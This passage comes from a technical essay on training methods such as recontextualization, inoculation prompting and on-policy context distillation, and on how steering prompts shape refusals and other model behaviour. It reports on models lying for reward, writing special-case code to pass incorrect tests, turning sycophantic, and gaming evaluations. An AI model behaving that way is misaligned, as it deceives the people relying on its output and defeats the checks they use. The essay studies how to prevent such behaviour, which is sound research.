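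Recontextualization is meant to protect a model from a flawed reward. If lying sometimes earns a high score, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to lie. With recontextualization, the model lies less often during training and learns to be honest in contexts that would have allowed a lie. Without any improvement to the reward, the method reduced deception and kept models from putting evaluation metrics ahead of the quality of a chat answer, writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests, or becoming sycophantic.

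For this method, the relevant ratio is

p(y | discouraging prompt, x) / p(y | permissive prompt, x).

When the two prompts are the same, the ratio is 1 for every answer and only the reward changes the model. The more the prompts differ, the more the model learns from the difference. In the earlier coding experiment, the swap went in the opposite direction, and gaming rose in two models. The safety of training on answers from a different prompt therefore depends on the direction of the swap. Recontextualization may also weaken instruction following more generally, because it teaches a model to ignore permission that its prompt gives.

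Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets that teach an unwanted trait, using a prompt that asks for that trait. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt, models still learned the narrow behaviour in each of three datasets but showed almost none of the broad misalignment that such data usually cause. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the same main title, found that prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without a training run.

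This suggests a way to remove only part of the guidance from safety data. If a refusal instruction also makes answers terse, the developer could replace it with "Answer briefly" in the training prompt. Short answers are already likely under that prompt, so training on them should do less to make the model terse without it. The method would need testing on refusals, where brevity and refusal may be hard to separate.

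### Scoring the student's own answers

On-policy context distillation also aims at the guided model, but the student writes the training text, as in the online self-distillation that Lee and colleagues tested. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the guided teacher be either a copy of the student or a larger model. With q for the teacher and T for the number of tokens, training minimises the average, over the student's answers, of

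(1/T) Σ KL(p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y_<t)), summed over positions t.

Fine-tuning on accepted steered answers instead minimises KL(q+‖p_θ). The two objectives differ in the direction of the divergence, the source of the text, and whether the text is filtered.

The direction of the KL divergence matters whenever the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a student reproduces steering B's accepted mix except that it never redirects. KL(q+‖p_θ) is then infinite, while the reverse, KL(p_θ‖q+), is only 0.11. If the student instead matches q+ in 90% of its answers and complies in the other 10%, the forward divergence is 0.11 and the reverse is infinite. The on-policy objective therefore heavily penalizes answers that the teacher avoids, but only lightly penalizes losing a kind of acceptable answer. This is mostly good for safety, but it could further narrow the range of refusals.

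In SafeSteer, Li and colleagues changed only the direction and had the student write the text in both cases. Switching to the forward direction, from teacher to student, lowered the average score across a mathematics and a coding benchmark by 0.8 to 4.3 points on all four models.

Without a filter, the loss reaches zero only when the student matches q, including its unsafe answers. This hardly matters when a guard would reject almost nothing, but it matters for weaker models. Discarding the student's unsafe answers would remove the contexts in which the student most needs correction, without changing the target to q+. To train toward q+, the developer would need the ideal twist for the steered model, which nobody can compute exactly.

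Which model writes the training text determines which situations the student learns about. If an untrained student opens its answer to the phishing request with "Sure" 92% of the time, on-policy training shows it how the steered model would continue after that opening, and this may teach it to recover from a bad start. Few accepted steered answers open this way.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the training text's source by using the same forward divergence on text from either the teacher or the student. The task was to translate statements into formal logic, and the score rewarded answers that were consistently right. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the best student trained on its own text scored 58.2 on one dataset, compared with 51.4 for training on the teacher's text, and 89.1 compared with 73.2 on another. The two were about level on a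 third dataset.

On-policy training can also fail almost completely. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), putting past experience in the prompt improved performance on two tasks. Training on the teacher's text recovered 96.7% and 98.4% of that gain, while on-policy training recovered 9.1% and 0.4%. The paper suggests that the student rarely reached situations where the experience would have helped. Refusals should be easier to learn, because the decision to refuse usually comes in the first few words. But Ye and colleagues compare the teacher and student only on the student's most probable tokens, so training would not directly raise the probability of a refusal opening that ranks too low.

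The safety results concern the detection of hateful and offensive posts, not refusals. On Llama-3.2-3B, a safety prompt raised accuracy from 30.7% to 69.5%. Training on the prompted model's text raised the unprompted model's accuracy to 83.3%, and on-policy training raised it to 83.1%. On the other two models, on-policy training scored 1.1 and 2.4 points higher than training on the prompted model's text. Both trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B beat the prompted model by almost 14 points, so they did not simply copy its distribution. Even when the target distribution is known, it does not fully predict how the trained model will behave.

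In a separate test with a larger teacher, on-policy training scored about 4 points higher than the alternative on unrelated medical questions. This advantage may not extend to refusals, since ThinkSafe was safer than online self-distillation in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

### What else the guidance changes

Those who favour p+ can agree that some refusals are better than others but object to using steering to express that preference. The implied score, β log w, is a sum over every token in the answer. A developer may have chosen one feature, such as citing a policy, but the instruction can also shift the tokens that set tone, length and readiness to refuse. The number-sequence experiments suggest that readers cannot see some of these shifts.

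Other assistants had written part of the training data for *Jais 3*, which led to a visible kind of unwanted transfer. The developers removed "identity leaks" from one dataset and trained the model on questions about its own identity in 26 languages. Such leaks are easier to search for than a slightly colder tone because they involve a wrong name.

The kind of guidance teachers receive also affects how well students do on other datasets. Yu and colleagues gave teachers either the correct formal translation of each problem or a general rule about formatting. Students did about equally well with either on the dataset they had trained on. On other datasets, the general rule was better in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 points. If the same holds for safety, a written policy is better guidance than a reference answer for each prompt. But formatting errors in logic are much easier to describe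 in a rule than good judgement about harmful requests.

### Separating intended changes from unintended ones

A developer can separate the two by deciding, before generating any data, which features should change. Sort the accepted answers into kinds by those features. The distortion then splits exactly:

KL(q+‖p+) = KL between the two mixes of kinds + average KL within each kind.

The average uses q+'s mix. The first term covers the features the developer chose to look at, and the second covers everything else. If the first term is small and the second is large, steering has mostly changed things nobody asked for. The developer may want a particular new mix, though, so a small first term isn't the goal.

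Suppose that mix is 10% curt refusals, 70% refusals with reasons and 20% redirections. Among all distributions with this mix, the closest to the old model keeps p+'s proportions within each kind. Its divergence from p+ is 0.04, about a tenth of steering B's 0.38. So the developer can get better refusals than under p+ while moving the model much less than steering B does. Eikema and colleagues set a target of this form when they asked for biographies of scientists, half of them about women.

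Weighting each curt refusal by 0.17, each refusal with reasons by 2.3 and each redirection by 2 gives Steering B's data the new mix. The effective fraction is 0.49, so 500 accepted answers are equivalent to about 244 equally weighted ones. Calculating these weights requires only a count of each kind of answer, not the probability of any answer, so the method stays usable for long reasoning traces. It doesn't correct differences within a kind, which would require weights based on w, and those have high variance.

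The developer can find changes that aren't on the list by collecting native accepted answers to a sample of prompts and comparing their length, tone and stated reasons with those of the steered answers. Harmless prompts need a separate check, because the developer can't tell from harmful requests alone whether the model will refuse too much.

Attributing a change in the trained model to the guidance requires a controlled experiment. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) has a suitable design for on-policy distillation. Each main comparison varied only the teacher's context and kept the starting model, student prompt, training set, amount of training and loss fixed. However, the teacher used Qwen3's thinking template, while the student used its template for answering directly. All the guided conditions shared that difference, so it can't explain gaps between them, but it could affect what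 every student learned.

Another useful control keeps the extra text but breaks its connection with the answers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained models on politically slanted articles, with a label for the slant in each prompt, then asked for unbiased writing. Even-handedness was 64.8% with correct labels, 49.4% with shuffled labels and 49.8% with none, so the labels' meaning must have caused the gain. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so correct labels only limited the damage from biased data. For refusals, the developer could generate one dataset with an irrelevant instruction about as long as the instruction to refuse. A change in tone that appears with both instructions would not come from the request to refuse.

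Developers' reports rarely let readers attribute a result to the changed target. OpenAI's account shows that the company used deliberative alignment on its o-series models and that o1 scored well, but it gives no steering ratios and no comparison with a model trained on native answers that passed the same reward model. Because o1 also went through reinforcement learning and differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, its scores can't isolate the effect of the changed target.

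*Jais 3* isolates the effect of its deployed system prompt on safety by testing the model with and without it, but states that the prompt's effect on capability was not measured. The pipeline in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* saves raw requests and responses, with source metadata, before converting them for training. If those records include the guidance, and the developers still have the model that wrote the answers, they could calculate the steering ratios now.
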